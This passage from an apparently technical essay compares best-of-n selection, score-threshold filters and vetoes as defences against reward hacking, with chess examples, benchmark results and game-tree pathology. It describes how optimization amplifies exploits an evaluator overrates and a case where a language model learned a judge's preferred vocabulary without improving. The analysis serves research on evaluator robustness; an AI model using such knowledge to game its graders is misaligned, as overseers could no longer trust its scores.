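Iyengar gives an exact formula for drawing n independent options and choosing at random among those that pass. Iyengar uses it for correct answers, but it works just as well for exploits. If b is the exploit's base probability, the chance of choosing it is

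(b/q) × [1 − (1 − q)^n]

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one draw passes. It is at most 1, so the chance of choosing the exploit is at most b/q.

| Options drawn (n) | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n picks the exploit | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Filter with a 20% pass rate picks the exploit | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

At n = 1,000, selection is over a hundred times as likely as the filter to pick the exploit, but it keeps only one option in a thousand, while the filter keeps one in five. Best-of-5, which also keeps one in five, picks the exploit about 0.5% of the time, as the filter does.

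A 20% filter and best-of-5 match because they put the same limit on how much more likely an option can become. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular option, assuming that no two options have the same score. It is the probability that all n draws score no higher than that option, minus the probability that they all score strictly lower. For the top-scored option, with base probability b, this is 1 − (1 − b)^n, which is at most nb and very close to nb when the option is rare. No other option can exceed n times its base probability either. A filter with a pass rate of 1/n has the same limit.

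Thresholding is therefore not safer in itself. A developer with 1,000 candidates could get the same protection by choosing five at random and taking the top-scored one. In practice, the methods differ because each extra draw raises the limit for best-of-n but not for a filter.

### Distance from the base policy

By the usual measures of distance, the filter actually moves further from the base policy than best-of-n does. Every option that passes becomes exactly 1/q times as likely, so the two divergences used in the previous section are easy to calculate:

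KL = log(1/q) and χ² = 1/q − 1

The table compares the filter with best-of-5, using the best-of-n formulas from that section. Both have a limit of five times the base probability. The row for average scores assumes that the base policy's scores follow a bell curve.

| | Best-of-5 | Filter with a 20% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in an option's probability | 5 times | 5 times |
| KL divergence | 0.81 | 1.61 |
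| Chi-squared divergence | 1.78 | 4.00 |
| Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| Chance of outscoring a random draw | 83% | 90% |

The filter makes every option in the top fifth of the ranking five times as likely as it is under the base policy, while best-of-5 does so only for options at the very top. Best-of-5 makes an option just above the filter's threshold about twice as likely, and a third of the time it returns something from the lower four fifths. If exploits were spread evenly through the top fifth instead of concentrated at the very top, the filter would be more dangerous, because it would pick them 5 times as often as the base policy does, compared with 3.4 times for best-of-5.

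In return, the filter gets higher scores, as Taylor's proof implies it should. On average, it doesn't need more draws either, since drawing until something passes takes five attempts. Best-of-8 reaches about the same average score as the filter (1.42). Its KL divergence (1.20) and chi-squared divergence (3.27) are both lower than the filter's, but it can make an exploit eight times as likely, so which rule looks safer depends on the measure.

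The best-of-n formulas also overstate the distance when the same option can come up more than once. Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives similar bounds for chi-squared and other divergences. The gap can be large when there are few options. For best-of-64 in the eight-move position, the formulas give a KL divergence of 3.17 and a chi-squared divergence of 31, but the true values are 2.08 and 7. The formulas are close to exact for long answers from a language model, which rarely produces the same answer twice.

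Neither divergence depends on where the exploits are. Wahi argues that distance from the base policy is not enough to rank methods by their vulnerability to reward hacking. A method may move far from the base policy where the evaluator is accurate, or move only slightly and concentrate on a nearby exploit. For example, Laidlaw's bound is better for best-of-8 than for the 20% filter, because their average scores are about the same and best-of-8 has the lower chi-squared divergence. But best-of-8 can make a single exploit eight times as likely, compared with five times for the filter.

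### What a veto adds

A veto keeps the chooser's ranking of the accepted options, whereas picking among them at random discards any information a better chooser has about them. With a veto, the evaluator only has to detect some of the chooser's worst mistakes, and doesn't have to be better than the chooser overall.

A veto also limits exploits more tightly than 1/q if its fallback is a single fixed option, such as a robot staying still. The veto then can't make any other option more likely than it was when the chooser acted alone. An exploit that the chooser would pick 0.1% of the time still happens at most 0.1% of the time, however highly the evaluator scores it. If the fallback is instead the next option on the chooser's list, an exploit can become more likely, because the veto may reject everything the chooser ranked above it.

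Whether a veto helps overall depends on the bad choices it catches, the good choices it wrongly rejects, and what replaces them. If good choices are worth v_good, bad ones v_bad and replacements r on average, then

net gain = P(bad and rejected) × (r − v_bad) − P(good and rejected) × (v_good − r)

Suppose 10% of a player's intended moves are bad and worth −2.0 pawns, and the other 90% are good and worth +0.4. The evaluator rejects 70% of the bad moves and 5% of the good ones. After a rejection, the player takes the next move on their list that passes, which is worth +0.1 on average. Replacing bad moves gains 0.10 × 0.70 × 2.1, or 0.147 pawns per turn, and replacing good moves loses 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.3, or about 0.014. The net gain is 0.13 pawns, which raises the player's average from +0.16 to +0.29.

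Now suppose the replacement is a random legal move worth −1.26 pawns, the average in the eight-move position. Catching bad moves gains only 0.052 pawns, because the replacement is nearly as bad, while rejecting good moves loses 0.075. The same evaluator, with the same threshold, now makes the player slightly worse. The veto could reject up to 54% of good moves before it stopped helping when the replacement was good, but only about 3% when the replacement is random.

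Iyengar's data on SWE-Bench Verified include a real case in which a filter rejected attempts with nothing useful to replace them. With one attempt per issue, submitting every attempt resolved 32.5% of issues. Submitting only the attempts that the verifier gave at least a 0.5 probability of being correct resolved 25.1%. The benchmark counts a missing answer as a failure, just like a wrong one, so the filter could lower the score but not raise it. The drop implies that the verifier rejected about 23% of the correct attempts.

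Filtering becomes worthwhile when more attempts are available, because another attempt can replace a rejected one. Iyengar's planner chose no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. If a wrong answer did more damage than no answer, a filter might be worth using even with a single attempt.

### Average precision and precision at the top

The choice between a filter and selection also depends on which part of the ranking is most reliable. If Q(u) is the calibration curve from earlier, a random choice among the options that pass is worth

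V = (1/q) ∫ Q(u) du, from u = 1 − q to u = 1

This is the plain average of the curve over the accepted range, whereas best-of-n weights the right-hand end more heavily as n grows.

Iyengar proves the equivalent result for answers that are either right or wrong. Precision is the share of a group of answers that are correct. Suppose a share p of the base policy's answers are correct, and the filter accepts a share τ of the correct answers and f of the wrong ones. The average precision among accepted answers is

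τp / [τp + f(1 − p)]

and a random choice among them can't do better than this, however many answers the base policy supplies. Selection replaces this average with the precision at the very top of the scores. As the number of candidates grows, its success rate approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest possible scores. Iyengar points out that either figure can be higher, depending on how the scores of right and wrong answers are distributed at the top.

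The eight-move position can show both cases, if A, B and C count as correct. With the threshold at zero, three of the four accepted moves are correct, so average precision is 75%, but precision at the top is zero because H has the highest score and is incorrect. If the evaluator scored H correctly at −1.5 and the threshold were −2, six moves would pass and half would be correct, but selection would be right every time because A would have the highest score.

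SWE-Bench Verified provides the cleanest real comparison, because Iyengar used the same verifier's scores both to select the top attempt and to filter attempts by a threshold. With two or more attempts per issue, submitting the top-scored attempt resolved more issues than submitting a random accepted attempt, at every threshold tested. This verifier was evidently more reliable at the top of its scoring range than across all the attempts it accepted, at least for up to 16 attempts.

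On other tasks, picking the top-scored answer sometimes did better than filtering and sometimes did worse. Iyengar took the scores from Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers into one score. On MATH-500, the top-scored answer was correct 86–93% of the time with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% when language-model judges decided which answers to accept. On GPQA's science questions, the top-scored answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when a single judge decided which answers to accept. The evaluator differed as well as the method of choosing answers, so these comparisons can't show how much the method mattered. Iyengar suggests trying both methods on a small set of problems with known answers before choosing one.

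## How filters fail and when they turn into selection

A filter limits how often an exploit gets through, but if good options are rare to begin with, it can still leave a player choosing mostly among bad ones. Drawing more options doesn't fix this.

### The precision ceiling

As the previous section showed, a random choice among the accepted options is correct with probability

τp / [τp + f(1 − p)]

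where p is the share of the base policy's options that are correct, and τ and f are the shares of correct and wrong options that the filter accepts. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

odds of being correct after filtering = (τ/f) × odds before filtering

A filter that accepts 90% of correct options and 10% of wrong ones multiplies the odds that an option is correct by nine. If 20% of the base policy's options are correct, the odds go from 1:4 to 9:4, so an accepted option is correct 69% of the time. If only 2% are correct, the odds go from 1:49 to 9:49, and an option accepted by the same filter is correct 16% of the time.

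These figures are upper limits, because the filter may reject every draw. The table compares the chance that at least one draw is correct with the chance that the filter's choice is correct, counting cases where nothing passes as failures.

| Options drawn | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% correct: at least one correct draw | 20% | 67% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 20% correct: filter's choice is correct | 18% | 54% | 69% | 69% |
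| 2% correct: at least one correct draw | 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 2% correct: filter's choice is correct | 2% | 7% | 14% | 16% |

Extra draws make it more likely that something passes, but they don't change the proportion of accepted options that are correct.

When correct options are rare, accepting wrong options does far more damage than rejecting correct ones. At p = 2%, a filter that accepted every correct option would raise the ceiling only from 16% to 17%. Reaching 90% would require cutting the acceptance rate for wrong options from 10% to 0.2%. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found a similar asymmetry when many problems shared a limited number of attempts and a verifier checked each answer. Directing attempts towards the more solvable problems still helped when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers, but the gain almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones.

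The ceiling also varies between chess positions. In the eight-move position, the filter accepts all three sound moves and one of the five unsound ones. In a position with 30 legal moves and only one sound one, the same acceptance rates would let through the sound move and about six unsound ones. A random choice among those would be right about 15% of the time, compared with 75% in the eight-move position.

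### Asking more judges

A developer might try to reduce wrongful acceptances by taking the majority verdict of several judges. This helps if the judges make different mistakes. If most of them tend to accept the same wrong answers, a majority vote will accept those answers more often than a single judge would.

Iyengar gives an example in which 60% of wrong answers each pass three quarters of judge calls, and the other 40% pass one call in twenty. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, while the majority of a very large number of calls accepts 60%. If 90% of correct answers always pass and the rest never do, the extra calls don't change the share of correct answers accepted. If 40% of all answers are correct, the ceiling falls from 56% with a single call to 50% with the majority.

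Real judges behaved a little like this on the maths problems in MATH-500. Iyengar replaced a single call to one of eight language-model judges, picked at random, with the majority vote of nine such calls. Acceptance rose from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones, so the ratio τ/f fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. The share of problems solved changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

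On GPQA's science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%, which produced the 4.8-point gain mentioned earlier. So whether more judges help depends on the task, and a developer has to measure both acceptance rates to find out.

### Unit tests as filters

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already described the ceiling for computer programs. In their setup, a language model writes programs until one passes a set of unit tests, which check a program's output on particular inputs. They filtered programs with the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. They then ran the accepted programs on much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and treated those results as the truth about whether a program was correct.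 Most models wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often than stronger models'. Several models had a ceiling below the accuracy of a single program from GPT-4o, a stronger model, so no number of attempts would have let them match it. Programming problems with poor tests accounted for much of the difference. One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list, and an accepted program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they did not expose the mistake.

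Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when accepting a wrong program does harm. They scored a correct program as a gain of 1 and a wrong one as a loss of c, and did not penalize computing time or failing to find a program. Under this scoring, accepting a program is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c is 4.

On a single problem, every accepted program has the same chance of being correct, so the best number of attempts is either zero or unlimited. For a mixture of easy and hard problems, the best number can be in between. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of producing a correct program on half the problems and a 2% chance on the other half, and the filter still accepts 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. Programs accepted on the first attempt are correct 76% of the time. By the fourth attempt,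 most of the easy problems already have an accepted program, and newly accepted programs are correct only 48% of the time. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best policy is to stop after three attempts.

In the experiments, when the penalty for a wrong program was 4, five attempts or fewer were best for all four models tested from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all. When it was low, the best number of attempts was much higher for some models because their error rate rose more slowly with extra attempts, and the researchers could not explain why.

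Iyengar reports replicating the link between a model's ability and its false positives, but measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Iyengar's rate rises with ability. Across 17 models on HumanEval+, it ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with the models' accuracy was 0.97. Across ten models on MBPP+, the correlation was 0.95.

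Both findings can be true at once. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a strong model is correct 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is correct 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model's rate is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss a larger share of them.

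Resetting a score threshold can partly fix this problem, an option that pass/fail tests don't offer. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from a large and a small Llama model, using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. A developer who replaces the base policy should therefore reset the threshold too.

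### Wrongful rejection

On SWE-Bench Verified, a threshold of 0.5 did harm with a single attempt, because nothing replaced the correct patches that it rejected.

A second attempt can be enough to reverse the loss. If q is the pass rate, two attempts followed by a random choice among those accepted succeed with probability

τp(2 − q)

This is higher than p, the success rate of one unfiltered attempt, whenever τ is above 1/(2 − q). A very selective filter therefore needs to accept only a little over half of the correct answers. With the 90% and 10% filter and p = 20%, the success rate rises from 18% with one filtered attempt to 31% with two.

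The best threshold changes with the number of attempts. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar's planner used half the issues to choose a threshold for each number of attempts from 1 to 16, then applied them to the other half. On average, it solved 0.33 percentage points fewer issues than the best choice in hindsight. The shortfall was 2.62 points when the threshold was always 0.5, and 3.58 points with no filtering.

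More attempts won't help if the evaluator always rejects the only kind of answer that is correct. If a chess position has one sound move, a sacrifice, and the evaluator scores all sacrifices badly, the filter will never let the player make it. Stroebl and colleagues consider this possible but are unsure whether it happens in practice.

### Raising the threshold

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, express the filter's loss relative to an ideal choice in terms of τ − f, known as Youden's index. Rearranging their result gives the filter's gain in accuracy over a random draw:

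gain = p(1 − p)(τ − f) / q

A filter is worse than no filter if it accepts wrong options at a higher rate (f) than correct ones (τ). Because the filter's effect is divided by the pass rate q, a given difference between τ and f matters more when q is low, whether the difference helps or hurts. But τ and f also change with the threshold, and τ can fall below f when the threshold is near the top of the score range.

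This happens in the eight-move position. The table gives the result of choosing at random among the accepted moves, counting A, B and C as sound.

| Threshold | Moves accepted | Share that are sound | Chance of playing H | Average value, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | all eight | 38% | 13% | −1.26 |
| −2.0 | A, B, C, D, E, H | 50% | 17% | −0.52 |
| 0.0 | A, B, C, H | 75% | 25% | −0.03 |
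| +0.35 | A, B, H | 67% | 33% | −0.13 |
| +0.45 | A, H | 50% | 50% | −0.45 |
| +0.6 | H | 0% | 100% | −1.50 |

Raising the threshold to zero removes bad moves. Raising it further removes C, B and then A, until only H is left and the filter is the same as selection. The 1/q bound still holds at every threshold, but at the last one it allows H to become eight times as likely as before, which makes H certain to be chosen.

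A veto with a threshold of +0.6 also offers no protection if its fallback is the next move on the player's list. If the player intended B, the veto would reject every move until it reached H. With a fixed fallback, the veto would replace all seven moves other than H with that fallback.

### Comparing filters and best-of-n at equal cost

A stricter threshold also takes more draws. Rejection sampling, which keeps drawing until something passes the filter, needs 1/q draws on average, where q is the pass rate. When q is 1/n, it needs about as many draws as best-of-n. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this equivalence to compare the two methods on answers that are either right or wrong.

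Their main tool is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots τ against f as the threshold changes. The curve starts near the bottom left, where the filter accepts almost nothing, and ends at the top right, where it accepts everything. The area under it is the AUC used earlier. A line from the bottom-left corner to a point on the curve has slope τ/f, the factor by which the threshold at that point multiplies the odds.

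The curve is concave if it never gets steeper from left to right. Its slope at a given score is how many times more likely a correct answer is to get that score than a wrong one. A concave curve therefore means that an answer with a higher score is never less likely to be correct, i.e. the calibration curve Q(u) never falls.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws. Rejection sampling returns only answers from the top 1/n of the ranking, while best-of-n sometimes returns one from lower down, as in the earlier comparison of best-of-5 with a 20% filter. If answers never get worse towards the top of the ranking, replacing those lower-ranked answers with ones from the top 1/n can't reduce accuracy.

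Suppose the share of correct answers rises steadily from 0% at the bottom of the ranking to 40% at the top. With five draws, the filter's choice is correct 36% of the time and the best-of-n choice 33%. With fifty draws, both are correct about 39% to 40% of the time.

The filter's advantage over best-of-n can reverse when the curve isn't concave. In the eight-move position, a filter that averages eight draws passes one draw in eight and always plays H, for −1.50 pawns. Best-of-8 averages −0.80 because H sometimes isn't drawn. Best-of-n also has practical advantages, because the number of draws is fixed in advance and a computer can generate all the candidates at the same time.

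As the number of draws grows, both methods approach the same accuracy, because both end up choosing from the very top of the ranking. If the ROC curve leaves the bottom-left corner with slope m, the limit is

mp / (mp + 1 − p)

With 20% of answers correct to begin with, the limit is 69% for a slope of 9 and 90% for a slope of 36. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

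Results with few draws say little about this limit. A filter with a pass rate of at least 10% never separates the top tenth of the ranking from the rest of that tenth, so its results can't reveal whether the top 1% is entirely correct or entirely wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that either is possible for rejection sampling, and give a similar result for best-of-n. Knowing that the curve is concave rules out a decline but still doesn't show how much improvement remains. For best-of-2, the gain over a single draw is

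p(1 − p)(2 × AUC − 1)

Two evaluators with the same AUC will therefore look identical with two draws, even if one of them is much worse at the top.

### Tests on maths problems

Dorner and colleagues tested these predictions by having Qwen3 and Llama language models write and score answers to questions from MATH500 and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For each of a few questions, they sampled 1,000 answers and had other models score them from 0 to 10, usually averaging five scores per answer. They then estimated each evaluator's ROC curve and compared the predicted accuracies with simulated results.

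The predictions were close, within one percentage point even in an example with visible discrepancies. However, the researchers used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the curve and to run the simulation, so the match is better evidence for the formulas than for their ability to predict results on new answers. On one GSM8K question, the evaluators' best-of-n results were nearly identical up to three draws and then diverged. On another, rejection sampling did better than best-of-n even though one of the ROC curves was not fully concave.

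The researchers also ran both methods on the full test sets. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and two larger Qwen3 models (4 billion and 32 billion parameters) scored them. Rejection sampling stopped after 25 draws, and a question counted as wrong if no answer had passed. On both sets, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-n when little compute was used, but best-of-n caught up as the number of draws grew. On GSM8K, the two evaluators performed equally well with few draws but differed noticeably with more.

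The theorem applies to one question at a time. These results suggest that the pattern can hold across many questions, but they do not show that filters are generally better. Mukherjee and colleagues also limited how far each method could move from the base policy, and found that methods based on rejection sampling suited tight limits while those based on best-of-n suited loose ones.

### Same attempts, different rule

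In Iyengar's comparison on SWE-Bench Verified, selection beat filtering with the same scores. This need not contradict Dorner and colleagues, because their filter gets stricter as the number of draws grows, while Iyengar's thresholds were fixed at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If a filter accepts eight of sixteen attempts, choosing randomly among the eight ignores any useful information in their ranking.

Part of the gap also came from withholding answers. With one attempt per issue, selection always submits it, and filtering with the best of the three thresholds solved 1.8 points fewer issues. With 16 attempts the gap was 4.4 points, but an issue with no accepted attempt still counted as a failure, so that figure doesn't isolate the value of ranking the accepted attempts.

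In the earlier results, selection by Weaver's scores beat acceptance by judges on MATH-500 but lost to it on GPQA. The MATH-500 judges were a weak filter that accepted about half of all wrong answers, so selection may have won there because Weaver's scores were better. A fair test of the two rules would use Weaver's scores for both, with a threshold for acceptance.

### When the base policy already makes the error

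A filter limits how much more common an exploit becomes, which helps little if the exploit is already common. The second evaluator in Wahi's five-output example shows this. The base policy produces the outputs with the following probabilities, and both evaluators score them on the same scale as the true reward.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
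| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The first evaluator overrates d and e, which are rare. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 accepts c, d and e, and the outputs it accepts have an average true reward of 0.79, compared with 0.31 for a random draw. d and e make up 20% of the accepted outputs.

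The second evaluator is accurate except on a, which is worthless and makes up half of what the base policy produces. A filter with a threshold of 0.85 accepts a and c, and 76% of what passes is a. The average true reward is 0.22, lower than with no filter. Selection lowers it further, to 0.18 with two draws and almost zero with eight.

An ordinary test would at least reveal this fault. Across the base policy's draws, the second evaluator's scores correlate at −0.43 with true reward, compared with 0.93 for the first evaluator's. Common errors, which are dangerous to filters, strongly affect average agreement, but the rare errors that mainly endanger selection hardly affect it.

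### Training the base policy to pass

An exploit can also become common after the filter is in use, if developers train or revise the base policy to pass it. In principle this need not happen. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, with a penalty of strength β on KL divergence from the base policy. The best policy then gives each option a probability proportional to

b(a) × e^(reward/β)

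As β approaches zero, rejected options disappear, while accepted options keep their proportions from the base policy. Dorner and colleagues point out that rejection sampling produces this same distribution, so the 1/q bound still holds.

The guarantee no longer holds if there is no penalty, because every policy that always passes then earns the full reward, including one that proposes only an exploit. Real training may also fail to find the best policy for a given penalty, so the theorem describes ideal training rather than what developers should expect.

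Repeated rounds can also turn a filter into selection. If ideal training uses the same threshold each time, the second round changes nothing because everything the new policy proposes already passes. If developers instead keep the top 20% of the current policy's options in each round and train on those, each round can multiply an option's probability by up to five. An exploit that starts at 0.1% and always scores highest then rises to 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and finally 62.5% after four rounds, a 625-fold increase.

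Wahi describes a similar effect from a revised prompt, without any training. After an automated search changed a language model's instructions, the model began to use vocabulary that a language-model judge preferred. The share of its explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in identifying defects didn't change. The 1/q limit is relative to the revised model, which had already adapted to the judge, so the drop in that limit from 4.3 to 1.25 doesn't show that the filter became safer.

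A filter's errors can also end up in training data. Stroebl and colleagues warn that developers who train reasoning models on accepted answers will include some wrong ones. They suspect that this will hold back weaker models, but didn't test it. Iyengar recommends remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the model that writes the answers changes. Doing so requires a check other than the verifier, like the separate measure of defects in Wahi's case.

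## Repeated selection inside a search

So far, the evaluator has scored each option once. A chess program that looks ahead scores thousands or millions of later positions and uses those scores to judge the moves available now. In a procedure called minimax, it takes the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Each of these choices tends to select for errors, which can build up as the scores pass back through the search tree. Even so, looking further ahead makes chess programs much stronger.

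### A two-level example

Suppose the player has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and all four resulting positions are worth 0. The evaluator scores each position a pawn too high or a pawn too low, with equal probability. The lower of two such scores averages −0.5, so the opponent's choice makes each move look half a pawn worse than it is. The player then takes the higher of the two results, which averages −0.125, so the two biases nearly cancel. With eight moves and eight replies to each, the bias from the opponent's choice far outweighs the bias from the player's, and the average is −0.94.

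A bias that affects every move equally does no harm, but this one depends on how many replies each move allows. Suppose move X is worth half a pawn and leaves the opponent four equally good replies, while move Y is worth nothing and leaves only one legal reply. The evaluator makes the same one-pawn errors as before.

| How the program scores the two moves | Chance of playing X |
|---|---|
| Directly, without looking at replies | 75% |
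| By the lowest-scored reply, with independent errors | 53% |
| By the lowest-scored reply, with the same error on all replies to a move | 75% |

Searching one level deeper makes the choice little better than chance. The lowest score among X's replies is a pawn too low unless all four errors are positive, which has a probability of one in sixteen. If all the replies to a move share the same error, taking the lowest score adds no bias.

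Search helps when it reveals something the evaluator missed. In the eight-move position, the evaluator overrates H by 2.3 pawns. Suppose it does so because it overlooks a capture that the opponent can make next. After the capture, the evaluator can count the missing piece and correctly score the position at −1.5. Because the capture is the opponent's best reply, H gets that score too, and the program plays A. If the evaluator also overrates the position after the capture, the program still plays H.

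Even the bias against moves that allow many replies may be useful. In *The Nature of Minimax Search*, Beal (1999) reports that minimax can improve a program's judgement even when the scores at the end of the search are random numbers. A likely reason is that restricting the opponent's choices is often good in chess.

### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, several researchers tried to prove that minimax search improves decisions and found that, under simple assumptions, it makes them worse, an effect they called pathology.

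Beal's model, first published in 1980, has b moves in every position, and every position is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is lost only if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. If the share of lost positions, k, is the same at every level, then k = (1 − k)^b. The evaluator misjudges each position independently with a small probability p. Looking one level further changes the error rate to approximately

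p × bk / (1 − k)

This is 1.24p when there are two moves in each position and 2.82p when there are 40. Two levels of search with 40 moves therefore make errors about eight times as common. Most of the added errors occur in lost positions. The program must judge all b next positions correctly to see that such a position is lost, and a single mistake makes it look won.

*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) described an infinite class of game trees in which deeper search makes decisions more and more random. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) proved that pathology occurs whenever each position has enough moves and the evaluator has some minimum chance of giving it the highest possible score, whatever scores the other positions at that level get. As the search gets deeper, all the moves become increasingly likely to get that same highest score,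 which leaves the program to choose among them at random.

Nau also tested two simple board games. Players take turns dividing the board into b strips and discarding all but one, until one square remains, whose value determines the winner. In a P-game, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, each square's value is random and independent of the others. In an N-game, each possible move is randomly assigned +1 or −1, and a square's value depends on the sum of these numbers along the path to it, so neighbouring positions tend to be similarly good. The evaluator scores a position by the share of remaining squares that favour the player.

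The table shows how often minimax preferred a winning move to a losing one in games six moves long. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Levels searched | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-game, 2 choices per move | 80.9% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 100% |
| P-game, 6 choices per move | 61.9% | 60.2% | 59.2% | 56.5% | 100% |
| N-game, 6 choices per move | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |

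In the P-game with six choices, searching deeper made decisions steadily worse until the search came within one move of the end, where the evaluator makes no relevant mistakes. In the N-game, which has the same rules, searching deeper made decisions better.

According to Nau, Pearl showed in 1983 that, for a class of games like these, the evaluator's error must fall by more than half with each extra level to avoid pathology. Pearl also found that pathology disappears if some games end early, at random points in the tree.

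Nau tried replacing minimax with a rule that treats scores as independent probabilities of winning. If the opponent has two replies that leave the player with winning probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, minimax scores the position at 0.5. Nau's rule multiplies the probabilities and gives 0.4, because the player must be able to win after either reply. This rule avoided pathology in P-games and did about as well as minimax in N-games. But in a tournament of 3,200 P-games, it won only slightly more often than minimax.

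### Why chess mostly escapes

Chess has many moves per position, so Beal's first model predicts that deeper search should make a chess program play much worse. But Kaindl (1988), in *Minimaxing*, describes a tournament in which Ken Thompson's chess program Belle played copies of itself that differed only in search depth. Each extra level added about 250 rating points. The version that searched eight levels beat the seven-level version 16½ to 3½.

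Part of the explanation is that positions one move apart tend to have similar values. Beal revised the model in 1982 so that, in a fraction f of cases, all the positions one move away have the same outcome. With 16 moves per position, search reduces errors once f is above about 0.3. When f is 0.7, two levels of search cut the error rate more than fiftyfold, according to Beal's formula.

Beal checked this assumption on the endgame of king and pawn against king, where the correct result of every position is known. In 77% to 86% of positions, depending on the pawn's file, every move led to the same outcome. If outcomes were scattered at random, the figure would be about 25%. The observed shares correspond to f between 0.7 and 0.8, well above the level at which search starts to help.

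Pearl doubted that values in chess are so closely related, since a stupid move can spoil even a very strong position. He thought minimax might still be amplifying errors in chess, with other effects hiding the damage. Kaindl replied that a full search mostly examines stupid moves, which leaves most of the positions it reaches too lopsided for one more mistake to change who is winning. The evaluator can judge those positions reliably.

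Early endings provide another possible explanation. Abramson compared two evaluators in the same program in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013, originally 1985). Deeper search made play worse with the evaluator that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognised them at various levels. However, Kaindl notes that checkmates and stalemates usually made up less than 0.1% of the positions searched by one tournament chess program, and that search in chess remains very useful even when it reaches none.

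Kaindl thinks tactics matter more than the similarity of neighbouring positions. The evaluators of the time mostly counted pieces, which is a poor guide in the middle of an exchange or when one pawn attacks two rooks. Search plays out the captures, so the evaluator counts the pieces that remain. This would explain why search helps so much, whereas similarity mainly explains why search does no harm. Kaindl built a model around this idea but couldn't analyse it mathematically, and acknowledged that the explanation was still a conjecture.

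Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) later combined several of these explanations in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, which studied the factors that most influence pathology. According to the summary in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), they found that pathology is worst when positions have many moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the evaluator can give only a few different scores. They also found that pathology was not widespread in real games but could occur in some parts of chess. Deeper search can therefore improve decisions on average without improving them in every position.

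### How engines divide the work

Chess programs use an evaluator's quick estimates to decide where to search, then use the search to check those estimates.

Alpha-beta skips positions that cannot affect the result. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) calls it the most reliable pruning method in popular use. Suppose the program has already found a move worth +0.5 and is examining H. If the first reply it tries brings H down to −1.5, it can ignore the other replies, because they could only lower H further. The search is much faster when the program guesses well which moves and replies to try first, but even with a bad guess it ends up with the same score as a full search.

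Other methods can change the result. Beal describes programs that keep only the N best-looking moves, and others that stop searching a line if its direct score is below the best score found so far. These methods free up time for deeper search elsewhere, but they can discard the best move.

Keeping the N best-looking moves is a filter, and the deeper search chooses among the moves that remain. The search plays its own top-scored move, so the 1/q bound, which assumes a random choice among the accepted options, doesn't apply. If H passes the filter and the deeper search still overrates it enough to rank it first, the program will play H every time. Protection against this depends on how well the deeper search checks H, and that check may share some of the original error when the search uses the same evaluator at the end of each line.

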